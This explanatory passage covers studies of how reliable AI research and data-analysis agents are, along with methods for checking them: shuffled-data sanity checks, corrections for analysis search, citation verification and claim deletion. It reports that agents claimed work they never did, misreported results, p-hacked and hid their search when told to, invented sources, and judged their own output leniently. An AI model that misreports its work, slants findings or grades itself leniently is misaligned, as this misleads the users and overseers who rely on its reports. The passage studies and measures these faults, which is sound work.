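The researchers found no significant misreporting in either paper, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. Helper agents misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The numbers were sound but didn't support the papers' conclusions. The reviewers had worked on the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

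Lee and colleagues tested far more papers, 135 in all. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming scientific work, and 114 of the papers failed an integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never done. The newest models did much better. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, while six of the other agents had no papers that passed. No paper met all the conditions set by the scientists who proposed the projects.

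### A second model as checker

An AI judge carried out those integrity checks, so the results depend on how good the judge is. Lee and colleagues compared it with the scientists on a smaller set of papers. When its checklist covered a scientist's criticism, the judge agreed with the scientist every time on whether the paper had met its goal, 83% of the time on major weaknesses, and 64% of the time on overall quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it led to the new method, but the judge found the paper's comparisons with earlier work and rated them as substantive.

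The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote the papers that did best. The comparison with scientists covered only papers by three other models, so it doesn't show whether the judge was too lenient with its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. Their preference for their own answers over other models' answers was 7 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong than when they were right (95% interval 2 to 12).

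Asking for a review in a fresh session helps find faults. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a review agent that saw only the finished paper raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, including the hand-picked traits. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But it listed serious objections among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the review agent would have recognized a good one.

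Having a different model judge the work doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's code on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about their own code and the other's. Before the work began, all three models in the study predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence if they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

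A second checker catches fewer additional errors the more its misses overlap with the first checker's. Suppose each checker misses 39% of wrong solutions, as the agents in Luo and colleagues' study did. Only 15% of wrong solutions get past both checkers if their misses are independent, but 39% still do if both miss the same ones. Two independent checkers would also wrongly flag 19% of correct solutions, up from 10% with one.

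The strongest checks don't depend on a model's opinion. Ding and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. They found that data-science agents that write reports mostly grade their own work. Few conclusions about a courier or a disease can be formally proved, but a checker can still use evidence other than the agent's own account, such as the original request or the raw data. In the run with four missing experiments, comparing the results with the original plan would have shown that they were missing, whichever model made the comparison.

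## Testing a conclusion by repeating the analysis

A reviewer can also test a conclusion by having the agent repeat the analysis from scratch and comparing the answers. Suppose the furniture shop's agent redoes the courier analysis 20 times. If 19 runs find that deliveries have slowed, the finding wasn't a fluke of one run. If only 11 do, the original analysis could easily have reached a different conclusion, however confident the agent was.

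An AI model's answers can vary even when the data and the request stay the same. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), several models each analyzed 20 simulated samples three times. On samples with no real pattern, a model's three answers all matched 85% of the time for Sol, 80% for Opus, 70% for Terra and 45% for the smaller Qwen3-32B.

### Why one dataset supports several answers

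An analyst of the courier data has to decide when delivery time starts and whether to count cancelled orders. The analyst also has to decide whether to include the few parcels that took two months, whether to compare with the months before March or the same months last year, and whether to report an average or a median. Five choices with two options each make 2⁵ = 32 possible analyses, and a competent analyst could defend most of them.

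People disagree for this reason too. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same soccer records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference in that direction, and the other nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

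The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, the other factors that an analysis holds constant. One possible control variable is position on the field, because defenders get more red cards than other players. Comparing defenders only with other defenders can give a different answer from comparing all players. The analysts reviewed one another's methods before the final reports, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, but their results still varied.

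Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, object that the question was unclear, so the teams were partly measuring different things. The criticism is fair, but a precise question doesn't remove all the disagreement, at least among AI agents. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran agents built on four models on three datasets: the red-card records, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a long-running US election survey. With the survey, the agents had to test whether people who watch more television news hold political positions that better fit their stated ideology.

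A separate model read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. Among the survey analyses that passed, some still found a positive effect and others a negative one. These analyses differed in how many control variables they included, what type of statistical model they used, how they calculated the margin of error, and how they combined election years.

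### Comparing real data with shuffled data

Repetition alone can't expose an agent that tends to answer yes whatever the data contain. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* therefore adds a comparison with data in which there is nothing to find. The method is for yes-or-no questions, which the agent answers with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It has four steps:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately. Every value moves to a random row of its own column, so any remaining relationship between columns is due to chance.
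2. Prepare changes that shouldn't affect the answer. The study used five: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, swapping the names around, and opening the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes, or that it is no.
3. Run the agent 20 times with each change on the real data, and 20 times with each change on shuffled data. That makes 100 runs of each kind.
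4. Apply two checks to the scores.

The *Yes check* tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. A program draws 100 scores at random from the 100 runs, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times. The conclusion passes if fewer than 5% of these averages are 50 or lower.

The *Overlap check* is for whether the agent's answers on real data differ enough from its answers on noise. It uses the overlap coefficient:

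OVL = ∫ min(*f*_real(*x*), *f*_shuffled(*x*)) d*x*

The two *f*s are smooth curves that show how often each score *x* occurs on the real and the shuffled data. At every score, the formula takes the height of the lower curve, so the total is the area the two curves share. It is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. A conclusion needed an overlap below 0.2 to pass.

Suppose the shop's agent produces these scores when asked whether deliveries have slowed down. Four bands stand in for the smooth curves.

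| Score | Runs on real data | Runs on shuffled data | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 25–50 | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| 50–75 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 75–100 | 30% | 5% | 5% |

The overlap is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. Four in five runs on the real data gave a yes, so the conclusion passes the Yes check. But it fails the Overlap check, because the agent too often gives scores similar to those from the real data when there is nothing to find.

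### Results on 11 datasets

The study applied both checks to GPT-5.2-Codex, a model now well behind the best, on 11 datasets from published research.

| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | both |
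| Do dark-skinned players get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | neither |
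| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | neither |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | neither |

Someone who ran the agent only once could have got a yes on any of the 11 questions, including the six that failed at least one check. Failing both checks means the agent found no good evidence for a yes, but it doesn't show that the answer is no.

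Whether a borderline question passes depends on the cut-offs. The schools question would have passed both checks with an overlap limit of 0.3, and the mortgage question would have failed with a limit of 0.1. The mortgage question also passed the Yes check with an average score of only 53. One hundred runs were enough to show that the average was above 50, but 25 runs with the same average and spread would not have been.

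A pass doesn't show that an effect is large enough to matter, either. Another test used comparison data with a weak real relationship, explaining 1% of the variation in the outcome, instead of pure noise. The mortgage and red-card questions then no longer passed both checks. If a shop wouldn't change courier over a slowdown of less than half a day, it could similarly compare its results with data in which deliveries slowed by half a day.

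Eight of the 11 classifications settled within five to ten runs on the real data. The red-card question needed about 15 runs, the schools question more than 50, and the mortgage question about 100. With only two or three runs, a conclusion can pass the Yes check because all the scores happen to be above 50.

**Why agents find effects in noise.** In some of its explanations for high scores on shuffled data, the agent clearly misread the statistics. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a high one means the data provide little evidence of an effect. In one run on the question about affairs, the agent got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 and still answered 80 out of 100. In other runs, it tried several methods and based its answer on the one that gave a significant result. In a run on the shuffled chimpanzee data, one statistical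 model showed a difference between males and females while another showed no effects, and the agent answered 60.

A separate experiment compared repeated analyses step by step. The agents were most consistent in choosing the variable whose effect to study, which is usually clear from the question. They were less consistent in choosing control variables and models, and least consistent in the last step, turning mixed evidence into a conclusion. Swapping the column names tended to disrupt this last step most. That change is arguably less harmless than the others, since an analyst who trusts the names may study the wrong column.

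Running an agent 100 times would be unnecessary if it could tell how stable its conclusion was. The study compared agents' estimates of this stability, described in the first section, with the actual results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, the rank correlation was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. The estimates were therefore less useful when there was no real effect, which is when a reader most needs a warning.

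Three data scientists scored the 29 human reports from the red-card study on the same scale. They judged that the human teams concluded yes in 76% of their reports, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. The agent was therefore no less consistent than people on this question. But anyone with an agent can produce dozens of reports and keep only one, whereas a human team produces a single report and can be asked about it.

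### How the wording of a request moves the findings

People can often get the answer they want from an AI agent by asking for it. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents five versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, and one called it likely to be true. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that most strongly supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these also told it not to mention the search in its report.

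The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme instructions than with the skeptical ones, depending on the dataset. Most of that difference came from telling the agent to search. Expressing a belief alone made a modest difference. The checking model rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones, but the reports it accepted still leaned towards the requested answer.

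Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result is called *p-hacking*. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) studies it in two commercial agents. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarizes that work and the study by Bertran and colleagues as showing that explicit instructions can get agents to inflate their estimates, while neutral requests and hints about the expected direction shift the estimates only modestly.

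Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief alone can affect an agent's result more when the agent can try many models. Each agent tried 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. All had instructions to be rigorous, but some also had a paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state. On that question, the gap between the average estimates of agents given opposite beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even on shuffled data.

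In the first round, the two groups had nearly identical results. Their results diverged as the agents saw what they had found and decided what to try next. When a simple model showed a negative effect of immigration, one agent recorded it as consistent evidence. An agent with the opposite belief got a similar result, attributed it to differences between countries, and tried another model. Each reaction is reasonable on its own, so this kind of bias is hard to catch. A reviewing model found no major error in 86% of the final reports. Human statisticians checked 40 of the reports, and a majority found no major error in 31 of them.

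In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used newer models on the same immigration question and got a different result. An anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. This may be because the agents reported all their estimates, about 53 per run for Claude Code, and didn't have to choose one. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, its share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates barely changed. It had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. A reader would have had to check the verdict against the estimates to notice the problem.

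Slanted instructions can also make agents less likely to report that they can't do a task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included some published results that were impossible to reproduce because data or code was missing. With neutral instructions, Claude Code recognized all of these cases and Codex recognized 90%. When the instructions encouraged a search for confirming results, those rates fell to 70% and 60%.

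Even an innocent-sounding request can lead an agent to search for a significant result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest of the four 98%. For comparison, 15 unrelated tests on such data would produce at least one significant result about 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

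### Correcting for a search

Gunsilius and colleagues use repeated runs to correct a p-value for the agent's search among possible analyses. They restart the agent on many random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then divide the rate for subsets where that analysis looks significant by the rate for all subsets. If the result is 1, the agent chooses the analysis regardless of how it turns out. If it is 2, the agent chooses the analysis twice as often when it looks significant as it does overall, so p-values that should occur 5% of the time will occur in 10% of its reports. Multiplying a reported p-value of 0.03 by 2 gives a corrected value of 0.06, which is no longer significant.

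In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate back to nearly 5%. On real immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In some runs, agents also adjusted their own p-values, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to adjust for after looking at the data. The method doesn't account for a user who rewords the request after a disappointing answer, because it can replay only the agent.

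Miao and colleagues measure how unusual a reported result is among other acceptable analyses of the same data. They collected 4,392 immigration analyses that AI agents had produced and that had passed an AI review. Their *m-value* is twice the share of these analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. One human team had found a very strong negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative. Such a result may still be right if the team's method was better than the others, but the team should explain why it chose that method.

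### What repeated runs can miss

A conclusion can be stable across runs and still be wrong. Suppose the shop started selling wardrobes in the same month that it changed courier, and wardrobes take longer to deliver whoever carries them. If the data don't show what each parcel contained, the agent may blame the courier in all 100 runs. The conclusion will also pass the Overlap check, because deliveries did slow down. Someone who works at the shop is more likely to spot the mistake about the cause than another 100 runs are to reveal it.

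Repeated analyses can also agree because the model remembers the result. All 11 datasets in the sanity-check study came from published work, so the model may have seen the findings in training. In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, some agents repeated the published red-card result without analyzing the data. Partly for this reason, the researchers added the programming experiment, which was too recent for the models to know well, and reversed its hypothesis. This risk is much lower with a company's private sales data.

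The full procedure takes 200 runs per question. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each run of their agents, which took roughly 15 minutes. At that price, 200 runs would cost about $336, while ten runs on real data and ten on shuffled data would cost about $34. It makes sense to start with the 20 runs and pay for more only if the average score is near 50 or the scores on real and shuffled data overlap.

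Someone also has to decide which alternative analyses are reasonable. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm a reader and hide a real effect. An agent may also choose a narrow set. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Code to vary the key choices in one of her studies, with little further guidance, and it mainly varied the statistical model. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) had agents fix the full list of alternatives for each of 324 papers before estimating any of them, to prevent the agents from picking alternatives that give a convenient answer.

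A reviewer can't read thousands of analyses but can look for the choices that change the answer. These choices can be hard to sort. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the runs by Bertran and colleagues didn't fit a list of categories drawn up in advance. In the immigration data, however, the choice of immigration measure stood out. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly showed a negative effect, while those that used the number arriving were much more likely to show a positive one. A reviewer could therefore set most of the 4,392 analyses aside and start by deciding which measure fits the question.

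## Checking claims drawn from documents and the web

An agent that misreads a document once may misread it the same way in every run, so repeating an analysis won't show whether the courier's terms promise a refund for any parcel more than five days late.

### Four ways a cited claim can go wrong

**The source doesn't exist.** The report links to a page the courier never published, because the agent made up a plausible address on the courier's website.

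**The source exists but doesn't support the claim.** The courier's terms promise refunds only for express parcels. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a real case in which an agent wrote that a $1 billion investment in AI by the accounting firm PwC was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release the agent cited gives the $1 billion figure but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent had read but didn't cite.

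**The source supports the claim but is wrong or out of date.** The terms on the page do include the refund, but the courier replaced them in March.

**A report's facts can all be correct without supporting its conclusion.** For example, a report could correctly state that a company's current courier refunds late parcels and a rival doesn't, then conclude that staying with the current courier is cheaper. That doesn't follow, because the rival's parcels may rarely be late.

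A reviewer can catch most invented sources in seconds by clicking the link, but needs a second source to find out that a page is out of date. Faulty conclusions are the hardest to catch, because each citation behind them passes when checked on its own.

### How a benchmark checks a report

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, gave 100 research tasks to nine commercial systems, mostly in August and September 2025, and published the results in January 2026. An AI agent built on the small model GPT-5 mini checked the 900 reports:

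1. It splits the report into parts.
2. From each part, it picks out statements that someone could check, such as those with numbers, dates, events or names.
3. It searches the web for evidence on each statement, whether or not the report cited a source for it.
4. It labels the statement "right" if the evidence supports it, "wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, and "unknown" if there is too little evidence.
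5. The score is the number of right statements divided by the number of all statements.

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 61% | 11% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 61 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

The other four systems scored between 62% and 76%. Perplexity scored 59% because the checker found evidence against 15% of its statements and not enough evidence about another 26%, some of which may be true.

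The checker also makes mistakes. It agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. When one expert reviewed 20 of the disagreements, they judged the checker right in 14. That expert had help from GPT-5.2, which may have biased them towards the checker's answer. Either way, the differences between OpenAI, Gemini and DeepSeek, which all scored between 76% and 77%, are too small to mean much.

Because the checker searches the web instead of relying on the cited page, it can catch a claim that matches an outdated source. But its score combines such claims with ones that the system made up or based on a misreading, so it doesn't show how often the error came from the source.

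### Links that open and pages that don't support the claim

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) measured how often cited web addresses are invented. It counted an address as invented if the address didn't open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. For ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, the share ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%.

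Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest rate and also cited the most addresses, at 113 per question. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its addresses, and another 6.6% led to pages that had gone offline. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invention conservative, but the archive doesn't hold every page, so some of the "invented" addresses may have been real.

This error is easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for testing their links, the share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, used the tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged. Invented references have also reached official reports, as a later section describes.

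A link that opens may still not support the sentence that cites it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in May 2026. For each cited sentence, the study checked whether the link opened, then used an AI judge to decide whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
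|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 linked to supported the facts they were cited for, but a reviewer who opened the links and glanced at the pages would have found almost nothing wrong.

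More searching made the citations less accurate. Pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited facts when it could use its search tools only twice, but 17% when it could use them up to 150 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to keep track of. The scoring method may also contribute. If a passage has one citation at the end, the method applies it to every uncited sentence before it, so a report with long passages and few citations loses marks for sentences that the model may not have meant the citation to cover.

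### Conclusions that go further than the evidence

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies *smoothing*, in which a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. In one example, a report concluded that a newer way of generating images was more promising than diffusion, the usual method. A paper it cited did find that people preferred the new model's images, but in that paper's table, the new model scored lower than a diffusion model on an automated test.

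For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent collects supporting evidence from all the pages the report cites, and another looks for evidence that contradicts or limits it. An AI judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across 65 questions, 27.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 51.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.4% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 4 or 5 were rare for Sol (2.3%) and Opus (3.6%) but not for Gemini (35.3%).

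These results, from October 2026, cover much newer models than the other studies, so overstated conclusions are not limited to older systems. However, the method looks for contrary evidence only in pages that the report cites, so an agent that ignored every unfavourable source could still score well. Gemini also cited two to five times as many documents as Sol, which gave the second agent more places to find objections. A later section covers how accuracy varies by statement type in reports by Kosmos, an AI research agent.

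The October 2026 error analysis by Yu and colleagues, introduced in the first section, counted related problems in the records of 100 runs for each of two systems. The system running on GPT-5 made claims that went beyond the evidence it found in 25 runs, and ignored contradictions or relied too heavily on one source in 10. For the system running on the smaller Step-3.5-Flash, the corresponding counts were 80 and 23. GPT-5, which powered the better system, also judged the runs. Many of the unsupported claims filled gaps where the agent had found nothing, so they include invented facts as well as conclusions that don't follow from the evidence.

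### Why the scores can't be compared

A reader might take all these percentages as measurements of one thing, the reliability of AI research reports, but each study counts something different:

| Study | What it counts | What it mainly detects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, April 2026 | Cited addresses | Sources that don't exist | 3–13% invented |
| Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | Cited sentences | Sources that don't support the claim | 39–77% supported (leading models) |
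| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Checkable statements | Claims that are false or can't be confirmed | 59–82% right |
| Singha Roy and colleagues, October 2026 | Main conclusions | Conclusions stronger than the evidence | 23–93% overstated |
| Yu and colleagues, October 2026 | Whole runs | Claims beyond the evidence | 25% and 80% of runs affected |
| *DRACO*, February 2026 | Points on experts' checklists | Expected facts that are missing or wrong | 42–71% of points |

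A study's error rate can depend heavily on whether it counts claims or reports. If 1% of claims are unsupported and each report contains 100 independent claims, about 63% of reports will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, doesn't measure any of the four errors directly. Experts wrote a checklist for each of 100 tasks, with 39 items on average, and gave each item a weight. The score is the total weight of the items a report meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Harmful items have negative weights, down to −500 for dangerous medical advice. About half of the items concern facts a good report should state, and nearly all of those have positive weights. A report therefore loses points for leaving out an expected fact, but a false statement that isn't on the checklist usually doesn't lower the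 score. Perplexity's own system had the best score for factual accuracy, 67.9%, but this doesn't mean that 67.9% of its statements were true.

Scores also depend on the choice of judge. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems stayed in the same order, so the benchmark is better for ranking systems than for estimating how good each one is. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists later DRACO scores of up to 86.4%, for Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic ran that test with its own model as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's test and 58.8% in another company's test with a different judge.

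The same system can look good or bad depending on what a test measures. *DREAM* (2026) gave Tongyi Deep Research a factuality score of 55, the second best of three open-source systems, but a citation score of about 1, because the system hardly ever linked its claims to sources.

Using the same tasks doesn't make results from different studies comparable. Rao et al., Onweller et al. and Yu et al. all drew on tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2026) but checked the reports in different ways. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons across benchmarks must allow for differences in settings, model versions and definitions. A buyer comparing two systems should look for a single study that tested both with the same judge, and check which errors that study could detect.

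### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

A report can pass through several agents, so a developer who wants to fix an unsupported sentence needs to know where it came from. In August 2026, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* presented a method for tracing such sentences and applied it to three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

The method starts with a sentence in the final report whose citations don't support it. A language model compares the sentence with everything the lead agent, which assembles the report, had received from the other agents. It looks for four faults:

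- Nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- The support comes from material that had no citation.
- The agent had a citation but left it out.
- The agent kept some of the citations it needed but not all.

If the model finds a fault, the method attributes it to the lead agent and stops. Otherwise, the method finds the passage that the sentence relied on and repeats the test on the agent that wrote that passage. It continues until it finds a fault or reaches an original web page.

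For example, an AI-Q report described, without a citation, Berkshire Hathaway's plan to keep most of its major holdings. A researcher agent's note had the same information with a link to the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The lead agent dropped the link when it paraphrased the note.

| System | Agent | Its own sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Lead agent | 30.9% | 84.7% |
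| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | Lead agent | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (drafts the chapters) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Lead agent | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in more than twice as many of their sentences as its lead agent, but were assigned far fewer of the errors in the final reports. This is partly because much of what they write never reaches the report. The method for assigning errors also stops at the first fault it finds, which increases the lead agent's share. If a researcher agent makes up a fact and the lead agent then drops the fact's citation, the method assigns the error only to the lead agent.

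Agents that summarized one page at a time did best. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had problems 3.8% of the time, while its summaries of several pages had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. Many of the errors seem to start when agents combine sources.

Most of AI-Q's final errors were citation mistakes, and about 31% were claims that the agent's material didn't support. A claim with a missing citation may well be true, but the reader can't easily check it. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, had a worse problem, as 95% of its errors were claims that its material didn't support. Its lead agent often invented precise-looking statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them.

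The researchers then tried two simple fixes on AI-Q, either telling the lead agent not to use uncited information or giving it extracts from the pages instead of the researchers' notes. With each change, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors were about four points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The tracing results are also approximate, because they cover 20 questions and the method's labels matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences.

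### A confidence score for each claim

Tracing helps the developer, but the reader of a finished report needs to know which claims to doubt. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that gives its findings confidence scores. The agent divides the topic into sections and short questions. For each question, it repeatedly thinks, searches and reads, updating its confidence at every step. Confidence can rise when new sources agree with the tentative answer and fall when they conflict or the agent finds too little.

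The score comes from a part of the model that was trained earlier to estimate how well the evidence supports an answer. If the agent found three pages that confirm the courier's refund and none that contradict it, the refund claim would probably get a high score, even if all three pages had copied the old terms.

In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported a calibration error of 0.34 (0 is perfect) for this agent on a set of difficult search questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the models they compared it with, had 0.36, and GPT-4o had 0.39. They call the agent's error notably low, though it is only slightly lower than Claude's. The error is a normalized version of the ECE, so it isn't directly comparable with AutoHealth's 0.08. All the models in the comparison are much weaker than today's best.

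The test covered answers to separate questions, not claims in finished reports. After the search, another model (GPT-4o) turns the answers into paragraphs and writes the introduction and conclusion. A confidence of 90% in the answer "express parcels qualify for refunds" no longer applies if the paragraph says that all parcels qualify. High confidence in each of three facts also doesn't show that a conclusion drawn from them is sound.

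### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

Conformal factuality deletes doubtful claims until the remaining text meets a target, such as being entirely right in 80% of reports, so the reader doesn't have to interpret scores. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced it in 2024 by adapting conformal prediction, which the section on selective prediction explains.

The method needs a set of reports in which people have marked every claim right or wrong, and a confidence score for each claim. One way to get the scores is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how many of the answers contain the claim. The cut-off then comes from the mistakes in the marked reports:

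1. For each report, find the wrong claim with the highest score and write down that score, or 0 if no claim is wrong. Deleting everything up to that score would have left only right claims.
2. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest. With *n* reports, the cut-off is the number in position (*n* + 1) × target, rounded up.
3. In a new report, delete every claim with a score at or below the cut-off.

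Suppose the numbers from nine marked reports are 0, 0.30, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.91. For a target of 80%, the cut-off is the eighth number (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.72. A new report has ten claims, with scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.35.

| Target: reports with no wrong claims left | Cut-off | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 8 of 10 |
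| 80% | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 2 of 10 |
| 95% | none possible | 0 of 10 |

A 95% target requires the tenth number in a list of nine, so the method can meet it only by deleting everything. More marked reports would allow a 95% target, but keeping more text at the same target requires better confidence scores. If wrong claims rarely got high scores, the cut-off could be much lower.

Mohri and Hashimoto met targets of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. Their tests used short biographies, factual questions and maths problems, which contain far fewer claims than a research report.

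As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds only on average over cases like the marked ones, so reports on an unfamiliar subject may do much worse. A claim also counts as "right" if the people marking the claims accepted it. If they compared each claim with its cited page, a claim that matched an outdated page would still count as right.

Deleting claims can also change the meaning of the rest. If the report says "The courier refunds late parcels" and then "This applies only to express parcels", the method might delete the second sentence and leave the first. In 2025, Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed a stricter version, which keeps a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. On maths problems, they reached 90% while keeping at least 80% of the claims. This version is harder to apply to a research report, because the links between its claims are often unstated.

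John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed two other weaknesses in 2024. Their version adjusts for the topic, so that the guarantee holds for hard subjects as well as easy ones. It can also lower the target for a difficult question when meeting the original target would mean deleting too much text. The reader then gets more text with a weaker guarantee, which is more useful than getting nothing.

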